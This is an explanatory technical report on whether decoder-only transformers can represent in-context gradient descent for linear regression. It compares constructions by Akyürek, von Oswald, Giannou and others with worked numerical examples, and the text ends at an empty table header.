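# Can decoder-only transformers represent in-context gradient descent, and how do the constructions differ?

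## What does it mean for a transformer to run gradient descent on its prompt?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors (tokens) through a stack of layers and outputs a sequence of the same length. Large language models such as GPT-3 are transformers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers inside its layers. Once trained, such a model can use a few examples in its prompt to make predictions on a new task while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien". The model continues with "dog".

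One proposed explanation is that the layers carry out a known learning algorithm on the examples. The usual candidate is gradient descent, which starts with a guess at the parameters of a small model, measures the model's error on the examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats. Since 2022, several papers have proved that transformers can do this. Each gives a construction, which is an explicit choice of weights with a proof of what they compute. GPT-style models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can read only itself and earlier positions. Some of the best-known constructions assume a network without that restriction.

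### The regression task

Translation is a poor place to test the idea, because nobody can write down the correct algorithm for getting from "chien" to "dog". Garg and colleagues used a problem that statisticians know how to solve. The prompt is

$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{query}}),$$

where each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and each label is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ for some hidden vector $w$. The model has to output $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. In their main experiments $d$ was 20, and every prompt drew its inputs and its $w$ afresh from a standard Gaussian distribution. The network was a GPT-2-style decoder with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on nothing but such prompts. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) credits them with first formalising in-context learning,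 and much of the later theory keeps their task or a near relative of it.

Because each prompt has a new $w$, the trained network can't simply be reusing vectors stored from training. Garg and colleagues trained on about 32 million such vectors and computed that even the best of them, reused on a new prompt, would leave an expected error of around 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Their network's error was far lower, close to that of least squares.

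A transformer's fixed weights can, however, hold a procedure, just as a least-squares routine in a statistics package has fixed code but returns different coefficients for different datasets. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) make a similar point in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They note that ordinary least squares already counts as an in-context learner, and that the transformer is unusual because optimisation over many prompts produced the learner. In a transformer, the weights correspond to the code, and the coefficients are in the activations, the vectors that the layers compute anew for every prompt. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) hypothesise in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that the network encodes a small model in its activations and trains that model on the examples as it computes those activations.

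The running weight vector is the small model's current estimate of $w$. A construction may store this vector in a token, or store only each example's residual (the example's label minus the current prediction) and leave the vector implicit.

A one-dimensional case shows most of the arithmetic. The prompt contains two examples, $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the query $x = 1$. The small model is a line through the origin with slope $w$. No slope fits both examples, since the first requires $w = 3$ and the second requires $w = 1$. The query is 1, so the prediction always equals the current $w$.

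### One attention layer

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so any algorithm that combines examples has to go through it. Write $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ for the tokens as they enter a layer. The layer has four weight matrices, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $P$. Position $j$ forms a query vector $Qz_j$ (the name is standard, and has nothing to do with $x_{\text{query}}$). Every position $i$ forms a key $Kz_i$ and a value $Vz_i$. The inner product of key and query vector is a score, $s_{ij} = (Kz_i) \cdot (Qz_j)$. The layer turns scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ and updates each token:

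$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij} \, V z_i .$$

The $z_j$ in front of the sum is the residual connection. Because of it, a layer adds a correction to a token instead of replacing it, just as a gradient step adds a correction to the old value.

The constructions use three rules for turning scores into attention weights. We can compare the rules on a layer that reads only two positions, whose keys are the two example inputs, 1 and 2, using a query vector of 1 and then of −1.

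| Attention | Rule for $a_{ij}$ | Weights, query vector 1 | Weights, query vector −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | $s_{ij}$ | 1, 2 | −1, −2 |
| ReLU | $\max(0, s_{ij})/N$ | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Softmax | $e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{kj}}$ | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.27 |

Linear attention keeps the sign and size of each score, which makes it the easiest to do algebra with. ReLU attention drops negative scores, though a second copy of the layer with the sign flipped can recover them. Softmax attention, the standard kind, always produces positive weights that sum to one, so a negative score never becomes a negative weight. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose ReLU in *Transformers as Statisticians* for what they call technical convenience. They argue that its weights behave much like softmax weights in typical cases because they are non-negative and their sum is of order one.

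A full transformer layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs. A feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately, so it can't bring in new information from other positions.

### The causal mask

The sum above runs over all $N$ positions. When every example may read every other example in this way, the layer has full attention. A decoder-only transformer cuts the sum off at the current position:

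$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{j} a_{ij} \, V z_i .$$

With a causal mask, position $j$ attends only to the first $j$ positions, so ReLU attention divides by $j$ instead of $N$, and softmax normalises over those $j$ positions. A prefix language model uses full attention within the prompt and the causal mask afterwards. *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) compares the prefix and causal versions.

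The causal mask restricts the example positions but not the query position, which comes last and can attend to every example. The position that holds $(1, 3)$ can never use information from $(2, 2)$, which comes later. Adding layers doesn't help, because in every layer that position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which are under the same restriction. If an algorithm needs the residual of the first example under a slope that depends on both examples, the first position cannot compute it at any depth, so a later position would have to.

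Papers don't all use the word "mask" in this sense. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, uses "masked linear self-attention", but the mask only blanks out the query token so that its empty label slot does not distort averages over the examples. Every example can still attend to every other, so this is full attention in this report's terms.

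### Joined and alternating tokens

Before a transformer can process the prompt, someone has to decide how to pack inputs and labels into tokens. The joined format puts each pair into one token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and gives the query an empty label, $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. That makes $n + 1$ tokens. The alternating format gives the input and the label a token each, padded with zeros to the same length, for $2n + 1$ tokens. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, call the two "Concat" and "Interleave". For the running example they are:

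- joined: $(1, 3),\ (2, 2),\ (1, 0)$
- alternating: $(1, 0),\ (0, 3),\ (2, 0),\ (0, 2),\ (1, 0)$

The alternating format uses more positions and makes the algebra of gradient descent more awkward, since an input and its label are in separate vectors, but it has an advantage in training. Garg and colleagues trained their decoder to predict the label at every input position, so it predicts $y_1$ from $x_1$ alone, $y_2$ from the first pair and $x_2$, and so on. With a causal mask, one pass produces all these predictions, each based only on the current input and earlier examples. This wouldn't work if each token joined an input with its label, because a position can attend to itself, and the one predicting $y_2$ would already contain $y_2$. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason for separating inputs from labels in decoders. Joined tokens are fine with full attention and a single prediction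 at the end.

A researcher also learns more about the trained network by scoring every position. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that, given enough context, many regression algorithms make the same prediction on late tokens. The differences between them appear in the early predictions.

A decoder can convert alternating tokens into joined ones. Bai and colleagues construct one with two layers and three heads per layer that copies each input forward into its label's token, which turns the alternating prompt above into $(1, 0), (1, 3), (2, 0), (2, 2), (1, 0)$. The causal mask permits this because $x_i$ comes before $y_i$. The input tokens keep their empty label slots, so no answer leaks. To identify which tokens belong together, Bai and colleagues append to every token an example index and a flag that separates inputs from labels.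 Without some such marker, the first and last tokens of the running example would be the same vector. A construction for joined tokens may therefore still be useful for a decoder that receives alternating ones, although the causal mask is a harder obstacle than the token format.

### Which gradient descent?

The average loss of a predictor over the examples in the prompt is the empirical risk. For squared error, with the customary factor of one half,

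$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Full-batch gradient descent takes repeated steps against the gradient of this function, each using all the examples:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w x_i)\, x_i .$$

The bracket is the residual, and $\eta$ is the step size. In the running example, start from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.2$. The residuals are 3 and 2. Multiplied by their inputs and added up, they give $3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 7$, and $0.2/2$ times 7 is 0.7. Repeating the calculation gives:

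| Step | $w$ | Residual of (1, 3) | Residual of (2, 2) | Empirical risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.95 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.225 | 1.775 | −0.45 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.80 |

The last row is the least-squares solution, $w = 7/5 = 1.4$, which is the empirical risk minimiser. Each step halves the gap to it, from 1.4 to 0.7 to 0.35 to 0.175. After ten steps the gap is about 0.001, and it never reaches zero. Ding and colleagues give the general rule that each step multiplies the gap by $I - \frac{\eta}{n} XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. Here that factor is $1 - 0.1 \cdot 5 = 0.5$. With several dimensions, the gap shrinks at different speeds in different directions. Bai and colleagues quote the standard bound for a step size matched to the steepest direction, which says that after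 $t$ steps the squared distance to the minimiser is at most $e^{-t/\kappa}$ times its initial value, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature of the risk to the smallest.

In one dimension, gradient descent can reach 1.4 in a single step if the step size is 0.4. But that step size is right only for these two inputs, and the basic constructions store the step size in the weights, which must be fixed before the prompt arrives.

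The claim that a transformer does least squares is different from the claim that it runs gradient descent. If each layer takes one step, a network of finite depth stops short of the least-squares minimiser. A network can also reach the minimiser without taking any gradient steps. For example, Hagiwara's two-layer construction computes the fitted line for a one-variable regression from its closed formula, using layer normalisation (which divides each token by its own spread) to do the division. Its error becomes negligible as one constant in the weights grows.

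Single-sample SGD, short for stochastic gradient descent, uses the gradient of one example's loss at each step:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y_i - w x_i)\, x_i .$$

Gradient descent that updates on one example at a time may visit the examples in any order and revisit them. Online gradient descent is the special case that takes each example once, in order of arrival. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) credits the online form to Zinkevich and describes it as a step from the previous point, downhill along the gradient of the previous cost. With step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total loss after $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best fixed $w$ by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. This guarantee depends on the shrinking steps, and it is weaker than a guarantee that the final $w$ is the minimiser.

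A full-batch step is the average of the single-sample steps taken from the same $w$, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it. In an online pass, each step starts from the $w$ that the previous step produced. The second example's residual therefore already reflects the first correction, and the order of the examples affects the result. Starting from zero, a pass over $(2, 2)$ and then $(1, 3)$ ends at a higher slope than a pass in the reverse order, whatever the step size, because the example that fits a steeper line comes last.

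### Represent, learn, use

"Transformers do gradient descent in context" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The weakest claim is that a transformer can *represent* the algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights implements it. A construction proves this by algebra. In the running example, one would check that the query position carries the prediction 0.7 after the first step, 1.05 after the second and 1.225 after the third, up to whatever sign or scale the construction uses, and that the same weights work for every other prompt in the class. No experiment on a trained model can overturn such a proof. Akyürek and colleagues describe their results as bounds on the network size that suffices to implement "(though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

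To *learn* the algorithm, a network has to arrive at such weights through training, which depends on the data, the loss and the architecture. The clearest cases are networks trained directly on regression prompts. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) report that a trained single layer of linear attention matches their construction, and Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence result for a layer of that type. There is less agreement about bigger networks. Anwar and colleagues, including von Oswald, doubt that GPT-2-style models trained on the task run either gradient descent or least squares. In November 2026, Hagiwara still called it unclear whether training produces the implementations in the literature.

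*Use* is the claim that a particular language model gets its answer by gradient descent, for example when it completes "chien" with "dog". Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to the common practice of inferring this claim from the first. Language models are trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, which is very different from training on millions of neatly structured regression prompts. They also argue that the two can't be the same algorithm because in-context learning in real language models is highly sensitive to the order of the examples, while full-batch descent ignores it. That seems right for full-batch descent, but online descent also depends on order, and this argument alone doesn't rule it out. The hypothesis that Shen and colleagues set out to test is also very strong, since it covers any weights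 produced by pretraining and any well-defined task. A single counterexample would refute it, but would leave open whether some models do something like gradient descent on some tasks.

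## How can a decoder take a gradient step on a single example?

In what Ding and colleagues call probably the first formal study of the question, Akyürek and colleagues built their construction for an ordinary decoder. Its layers have a causal mask, softmax attention, layer normalisation and a feed-forward network with the GeLU activation function, and it takes the prompt in the alternating format. GeLU is the function

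$$\mathrm{GeLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt 2}\right)\right),$$

which is close to zero for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ itself for very positive $x$. The network takes one step of single-sample SGD on one example and then predicts the label of a new input. Akyürek and colleagues assemble it the way a programmer assembles a routine from machine instructions. They define four small operations, prove that one decoder layer can do each, and chain them.

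### Four operations

Each token inside the network is like a column in a table, with a fixed number of slots. The four operations read some slots and write the result to others.

| Operation | Effect | Part of the layer that does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mov | copies slots from one column to the same or a later column | attention |
| aff | multiplies slots by fixed matrices, adds the results and a constant | feed-forward network, with GeLU acting almost linearly |
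| mul | multiplies two sets of slots in a column, read as matrices | feed-forward network, using the curvature of GeLU |
| div | divides slots by the absolute value of another slot in the column | layer normalisation |

Only mov carries information between positions. The other three operations work within a position, and each does the same thing at every position at once because a layer applies the same weights throughout.

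In aff, the multiplier is a constant in the network's weights, while in mul both factors are activations and can change from prompt to prompt.

### How one layer does each of them

Copying requires attention to put all its weight on one position, but softmax gives some weight to every position it can read. The construction handles this with position codes, stored in reserved slots of each token. The query and key matrices read only those slots, so the data don't affect the attention weights. For each position to attend to the one before it, position $i$ gets the key $e_i$ (a vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere) and the query $N e_{i-1}$, where $N$ is a large number. Its score is then $N$ for the previous token and 0 for the rest. At the end of a five-token prompt, the previous token gets a weight of $e^N/(e^N + 4)$, which is already 0.9998 for $N = 10$.

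A layer can read one fixed position using a single slot, with a key of $N$ at that position and $-N$ everywhere else. The mask prevents positions to the left of the target from attending to it, so Akyürek and colleagues add an imaginary token with score zero, which absorbs the attention weight at those positions and contributes nothing.

Because the residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, the layer has to overwrite a slot by adding the new value minus the old one. The construction therefore uses a second attention head to subtract the existing contents of the working slots, so that they hold only what the first head copies into them.

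For aff, the feed-forward network has to pass sums through GeLU almost unchanged. It adds a large $N$ before the activation and subtracts it afterwards, since $\mathrm{GeLU}(N + x) - N \approx x$. Slots that should contribute nothing get $-N$, which GeLU maps to almost zero.

Multiplication uses GeLU where it bends. Near zero it behaves like $x/2$ plus a multiple of $x^2$, and squares give products because $(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2 = 2xy$. Hence

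$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\bigl(\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GeLU}(x) - \mathrm{GeLU}(y)\bigr) \approx xy$$

for small $x$ and $y$. Applied directly to $3 \times 1$ the formula gives 0.20, which is useless. If the layer first divides both numbers by 10 and then multiplies the result by 100, it gets 2.86. Dividing by 100 and multiplying by 10,000 gives 2.999. One layer can compute many such products in parallel, which is how mul handles vectors and matrices. Other smooth activation functions work too if they have curvature at zero. The function tanh has none there and needs a longer formula, and ReLU allows only a piecewise-linear approximation.

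The remaining component is layer normalisation, which is applied to the input of the feed-forward network. It subtracts the mean of a token's slots and divides by their standard deviation, so it would normally make every slot depend on all the others. The construction puts a large number $N$ in one spare slot and $-N$ minus the sum of the remaining entries in another. The mean is then zero, and the two large entries fix the standard deviation at nearly $N\sqrt{2/L}$, where $L$ is the number of slots. Normalisation therefore divides by a nearly constant number, and the next matrix multiplies by that number to undo the division. For div, the construction uses $Nc$ instead of $N$, where $c$ is the divisor. The standard deviation is then proportional to $|c|$, so normalisation divides by $|c|$.

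The linear maps and the residual connection are exact. The copies, the products, the GeLU bypass and both uses of layer normalisation are approximations whose error shrinks as $N$ grows. The theorem below states that an output entry is "equal to" the updated prediction, but for a network with finite weights this means equal up to an error that can be made arbitrarily small for inputs of bounded size. For any fixed $N$, the approximations fail on large enough inputs. Rounding error also limits how large $N can be on a real machine, because the product formula subtracts nearly equal numbers and then multiplies the difference by $N^2$. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that the operations are as precise as desired or as system precision allows.

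### The chain for one step

Their loss for one example is $(w \cdot x - y)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. The second term is a penalty that pulls $w$ towards zero, with strength $\lambda$. There is no factor of one half, so the step carries a factor of 2:

$$w' = w - 2\alpha\,\bigl(x\,(w \cdot x - y) + \lambda w\bigr).$$

When $\lambda = 0$, this is the single-sample update from the previous section with step size $2\alpha$. By Theorem 1, a decoder with a constant number of layers and a hidden size of order $d$ can compute $w' \cdot x_{\text{new}}$ at the position of the new input.

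The proof is a chain of nine operations. The table shows them applied to the first example of the running prompt, $(1, 3)$, to predict the output for the next input, 2. The starting weight is $w = 0$, the step size $2\alpha$ is 0.2, and there is no penalty.

| Operation | Column of $x_1$ | Column of $y_1$ | Column of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt, input slot | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Prompt, label slot | 0 | 3 | 0 |
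| 1. mov: copy $x_1$ to the label's column | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. aff: predict, $w \cdot x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. aff: subtract the label | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4. mul: multiply by $x$ | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5. aff: write $w$ into the column | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. aff: add the penalty term (zero here) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 7. aff: update, giving $w'$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8. mov: copy $w'$ to the new input's column | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
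| 9. mul: predict, $w' \cdot x$ | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The bottom right entry is the output. After learning from $(1, 3)$ alone, the small model predicts 1.2 for an input of 2.

The middle column matters most. Operation 1 joins the input to its label, much as Bai and colleagues' conversion layers do. Operation 2 uses the starting $w$ as a constant in the decoder's weights. Operation 5 writes it into the activations, and from operation 7 onwards the running weight vector is part of the data, stored in the token of $y_1$.

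The outer columns go through the same arithmetic, although they hold no complete example. Their label slot is empty, so they compute a step towards a label of zero. That happens to leave $w = 0$ unchanged in the table, but from any other start it would produce a wrong weight vector. The construction ignores the one in the first column and overwrites the one in the third. (The appendix prints the penalty in operation 6 with a minus sign where the update rule has a plus. For $\lambda = 0$ it makes no difference.)

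The nine operations take one layer each, so the gradient step takes nine layers. This number doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, because the $d$ products in operation 4 run in parallel. Each intermediate result is a single number or a vector of $d$ numbers, so the hidden size stays at order $d$. Ding and colleagues give a figure of eight layers and four heads, which they regard as a loose upper bound on what a transformer needs.

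### Why the causal mask does no harm

Two of the nine operations move information between positions, one from an input to its label and the other from that label to the next input. Both move it to the right, so the whole chain is compatible with the causal mask.

Whether a decoder can take a gradient step on a single example depends on the algorithm as much as on the decoder's weights. A step on example $i$ needs $x_i$, $y_i$ and a weight vector computed from earlier examples, all of which are available by the time the network reaches $y_i$. This isn't true of full-batch descent, because from its second step onwards it needs the residuals of early examples under a weight vector that depends on later ones.

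The causal mask prevents a second pass over the examples in their original positions, because the weight vector would have to move from the last example back to the first. A network can use the mov operation to copy earlier examples to a later column and process them again there, but Akyürek and colleagues' construction does not do this.

### From one example to many

Theorem 1 proves that a decoder can take one gradient step on one example. For a whole prompt, Akyürek and colleagues propose stacking groups of layers, one group per example. They support this with a short paragraph and a reference implementation. The extension is sound, but the second group can't simply repeat the first.

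One change is that the second group starts from a weight vector $w'$ that depends on the prompt, so it has to predict with mul. The first group predicts with aff because its starting $w$ is the same for every prompt. The second group also has to carry $w'$ from the column of $x_2$ to the column of $y_2$, where the second label is.

The other change is where each group copies. The first group copies from position 1 to position 2 and from 2 to 3, and the second copies from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. The position codes fix this schedule in advance, regardless of the data, by containing a separate key and query for every layer, so that group $k$ works on example $k$. Depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$, and a stack built for ten examples cannot take a step on an eleventh. Width is of order $n + d$ instead of $nd$, because each group can reuse the slots the previous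 group used for intermediate work. The remaining $n$ plausibly comes from the position codes, since more layers need more keys and queries.

On the running example, the second group starts from 0.6. It predicts 1.2 for the input 2, finds a residual of 0.8, and moves the slope by $0.2 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 2 = 0.32$ to 0.92. The query is 1, so 0.92 is also the final prediction. If the prompt lists the same examples in the opposite order, the result is different:

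| Order of the examples | $w$ after the first | $w$ after the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3), then (2, 2) | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| (2, 2), then (1, 3) | 0.8 | 1.24 |

Neither order reaches the least-squares slope of 1.4. For two examples, a start at zero and a step size of $\eta$, a little algebra gives the gap between the two orders:

$$w_{\text{second order}} - w_{\text{first order}} = \eta^2\,(x_1 \cdot x_2)\,(y_1 x_2 - y_2 x_1).$$

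Here that is $0.04 \cdot 2 \cdot 4 = 0.32$. The factor $x_1 \cdot x_2$ measures how much a step on one example changes the prediction for the other. If the inputs are perpendicular, it is zero and the order has no effect. Random inputs in 20 dimensions, as in Garg and colleagues' task, are usually fairly close to perpendicular, so swapping two examples matters less there than in one dimension. Smaller steps also reduce the gap, which is proportional to $\eta^2$, but they leave $w$ closer to where it started.

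### An exact update in place of the gradient step

The second theorem shows that a decoder can work from left to right without taking gradient steps at all. Its target is ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus the penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. The minimiser has a closed formula:

$$w^* = \Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

Inverting a matrix is awkward for a transformer. But each example changes the matrix only by adding $x_i x_i^\top$, and for a change of that kind the Sherman–Morrison formula turns the old inverse into the new one:

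$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} x x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x} .$$

Akyürek and colleagues start from $A = \lambda I$, whose inverse is $I/\lambda$, and apply the formula once. This chain has fourteen operations, more than the first, and is the one that needs div. Div uses the absolute value of the denominator, but this doesn't change the result because the denominator is never below 1. The depth is again constant, but the hidden size rises to order $d^2$ because a token must now hold a $d \times d$ matrix. With 20-dimensional inputs, the inverse takes 400 numbers, while a weight vector takes 20.

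Theorem 2 also covers a single update from a single example, and more examples need more layers. Later groups of layers would have to carry forward both the inverse and the running sum of $y_i x_i$. If they do, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the slope on the running example is $3/1.1 = 2.73$ after $(1, 3)$ and $7/5.1 = 1.37$ after $(2, 2)$. In the reverse order, it is $4/4.1 = 0.98$ and then 1.37 again. The final slope depends only on two sums, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward 0, the final slope approaches 1.4.

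The gradient chain's answer depends on the order of the examples and does not reach the minimiser, because the chain passes on only a weight vector, which is not enough to work out how well a new slope would fit the earlier examples. Passing on the inverse matrix as well fixes both problems, though it requires a much wider network, so the causal mask alone does not cause them.

### A loop in place of more layers

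A stack of layers has to be deeper for every extra example. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, avoid this by feeding the network's output back in as its input, which reuses the same layers. A transformer with 13 layers and one head can then run SGD for any number of steps.

One construction runs a 13-layer transformer in a loop and lays out the input sequence like a computer's memory. The first columns are a scratchpad, the next hold data (the examples, the weight vector, the step size and some counters), and the last hold a program. On each pass through the layers, the network executes one instruction. It applies a chosen function to the contents of two memory locations, stores the result in a third, and jumps to another line of the program if a given number is zero or negative.

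Every column carries its position as a binary code, and a pointer is a copy of that code stored elsewhere as data. The scratchpad attends to the column whose code matches its pointer. It also attends equally to itself, so attention returns the average of the two columns, and the feed-forward network recovers the target by doubling that average and subtracting the scratchpad's own content. The program moves to the next example by adding 1 to the pointer. In a stack of layer groups, the weights and position codes of each new group must specify the move.

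The program for linear regression does the same arithmetic as Akyürek and colleagues' chain. It computes $w \cdot x$, subtracts the label, multiplies by $x$ and by the step size, and subtracts the result from $w$. Then it advances the pointers and a counter. This takes ten instructions per example, each requiring one trip through the network. After the last example, it resets the pointers and starts another pass. The step size and the number of passes are part of the prompt, whereas the stacked construction has its step size built into the weights. Giannou and colleagues' accompanying formula sums the gradient over all the data points, but the program updates $w$ after each one, so it runs single-sample SGD in a fixed cycle.

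The result still depends on the order of the examples after more passes. On the running example, with a step size of 0.2, the slope settles into a cycle between about 1.48 after each visit to $(1, 3)$ and about 1.10 after each visit to $(2, 2)$. The least-squares value, 1.4, lies between them. The step size would have to shrink over time for the slope to get closer to that value.

The looped design can also train a small model that is not linear. Giannou and colleagues write a program for a network with one hidden layer,

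$$o = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The program computes the output $o$ and the error $o - y$, and sends the error back through the layers by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. For the hidden layer it multiplies the error by $W_2$ and by the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, so the program needs nothing beyond sums, products and the sigmoid itself.

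Softmax can supply the sigmoid. Suppose a position attends to $m$ positions, one of which has score $s$ while the others have score 0. The weight on that one position is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + m - 1} = \sigma\bigl(s - \log(m - 1)\bigr),$$

and a constant added to the score cancels the logarithm. Products come from softmax as well. If one score in the denominator is huge, the weights on the remaining positions are nearly linear in their scores, as long as those scores are small. For an activation function other than the sigmoid, Giannou and colleagues approximate it by a sum of sigmoids. In general the number of heads they need then grows polynomially with the number of steps times the number of data points.

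They also argue that iterative programs like SGD need either a loop or a network that grows with the number of steps, unless widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. They are cautious about using their construction as a model of what language models do, because they design the weights in a way that has nothing in common with training.

A further problem for a decoder is that these are encoder layers with full attention. The scratchpad is at the front and reads columns to its right. Moving it to the end would not be enough, because it both reads the memory and writes to it, and a causal mask lets information flow in only one direction between any two columns. A causal version would need to keep the weight vector, counters and pointers in the scratchpad itself, in the last column, with the examples and a fixed program to its left.

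## How does one linear attention layer take a full-batch step?

Akyürek and colleagues' chain takes nine layers to learn from one example. In parallel work, von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make a single one-head attention layer take a gradient step on all the examples at once. The layer needs no feed-forward network or layer normalisation, but its attention has to be linear, each token has to hold an input together with its label, and every example has to be able to attend to every other.

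Von Oswald and colleagues also show that an extra attention layer can build such joined tokens from alternating input and label tokens. But in their version, each input token attends to the label after it, which a causal mask blocks. A decoder would have to copy each input forward to its label's position, as Bai and colleagues' layers do.

### The weights

Each token $z_j = (x_j, y_j)$ has $d$ slots for the input and one for the label. The four matrices are

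$$K = Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I,$$

where $w_0$ is the weight vector from which descent starts. For $w_0 = 0$, the layer does the following to token $j$:

1. $K$ and $Q$ delete the label, so the key of example $i$ is $(x_i, 0)$ and the query vector of token $j$ is $(x_j, 0)$. The score is $x_i \cdot x_j$.
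2. $V$ deletes the input and flips the sign of the label, so the value of example $i$ is $(0, -y_i)$.
3. Linear attention multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results, which gives $\bigl(0,\ -\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j)\bigr)$.
4. $P$ multiplies this by $\eta/n$, and the residual connection adds it to the token.

The input $x_j$ stays as it was. The label slot becomes

$$y_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Bigl(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Bigr)\cdot x_j .$$

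The second form is the first with $x_j$ moved outside the sum. Its bracket is the weight vector after one full-batch step from zero, because at $w = 0$ every residual equals its label.

Other weights implement the same step. The weights affect the output only through the products $PV$ and $K^\top Q$, so multiplying the first by any nonzero number and dividing the second by it leaves the output unchanged.

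### Residuals in place of a weight vector

After the layer, each label slot holds $y_j - w^{(1)} \cdot x_j$, the residual of example $j$ after one step. The weight vector $w^{(1)}$ itself is not in any token. Von Oswald and colleagues explain this by rewriting the loss after a step $\Delta w$:

$$L(w + \Delta w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(w \cdot x_i - (y_i - \Delta w \cdot x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

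Changing the weights by $\Delta w$ has the same effect on the loss as lowering each label by $\Delta w \cdot x_i$, and the layer does the latter. A second layer with the same parameters can treat the residuals as new labels and take another gradient step from zero weights.

Ding and colleagues find it unnatural to let the labels move, and they consider the original extension to several layers unclear. Their Proposition 1 keeps the labels fixed and proves by induction that $l$ layers equal $l$ full-batch steps from $w^{(0)} = 0$. Write $r_j^{(l)}$ for the label slot of token $j$ after layer $l$, with $r_j^{(0)} = y_j$. The derivation above gives the amount by which layer $l$ lowers the slot:

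$$r_j^{(l-1)} - r_j^{(l)} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot x_j)\, r_i^{(l-1)} .$$

Suppose that every slot holds the right residual after layer $l-1$, so that $r_i^{(l-1)} = y_i - w^{(l-1)} \cdot x_i$. Substituting this and moving $x_j$ outside the sum gives

$$r_j^{(l)} = y_j - \Bigl(w^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - w^{(l-1)}\cdot x_i\bigr)\,x_i\Bigr)\cdot x_j .$$

The large bracket is the full-batch update rule, so it equals $w^{(l)}$. The claim holds before the first layer, when $w^{(0)} = 0$ and the slots contain the labels, so by induction it holds at every depth.

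The query token follows the same rule but starts with 0 in its label slot. After $l$ layers the slot holds $-w^{(l)} \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, the negative of the prediction, so the network's output matrix multiplies it by −1.

In the running example $\eta/n = 0.1$. In the first layer, the token $(2, 2)$ has a score of 2 with $(1, 3)$ and 4 with itself, so its label slot falls by $0.1 \cdot (3 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = 1.4$. The other tokens follow in the same way:

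| After layer | Token of (1, 3) | Token of (2, 2) | Query token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
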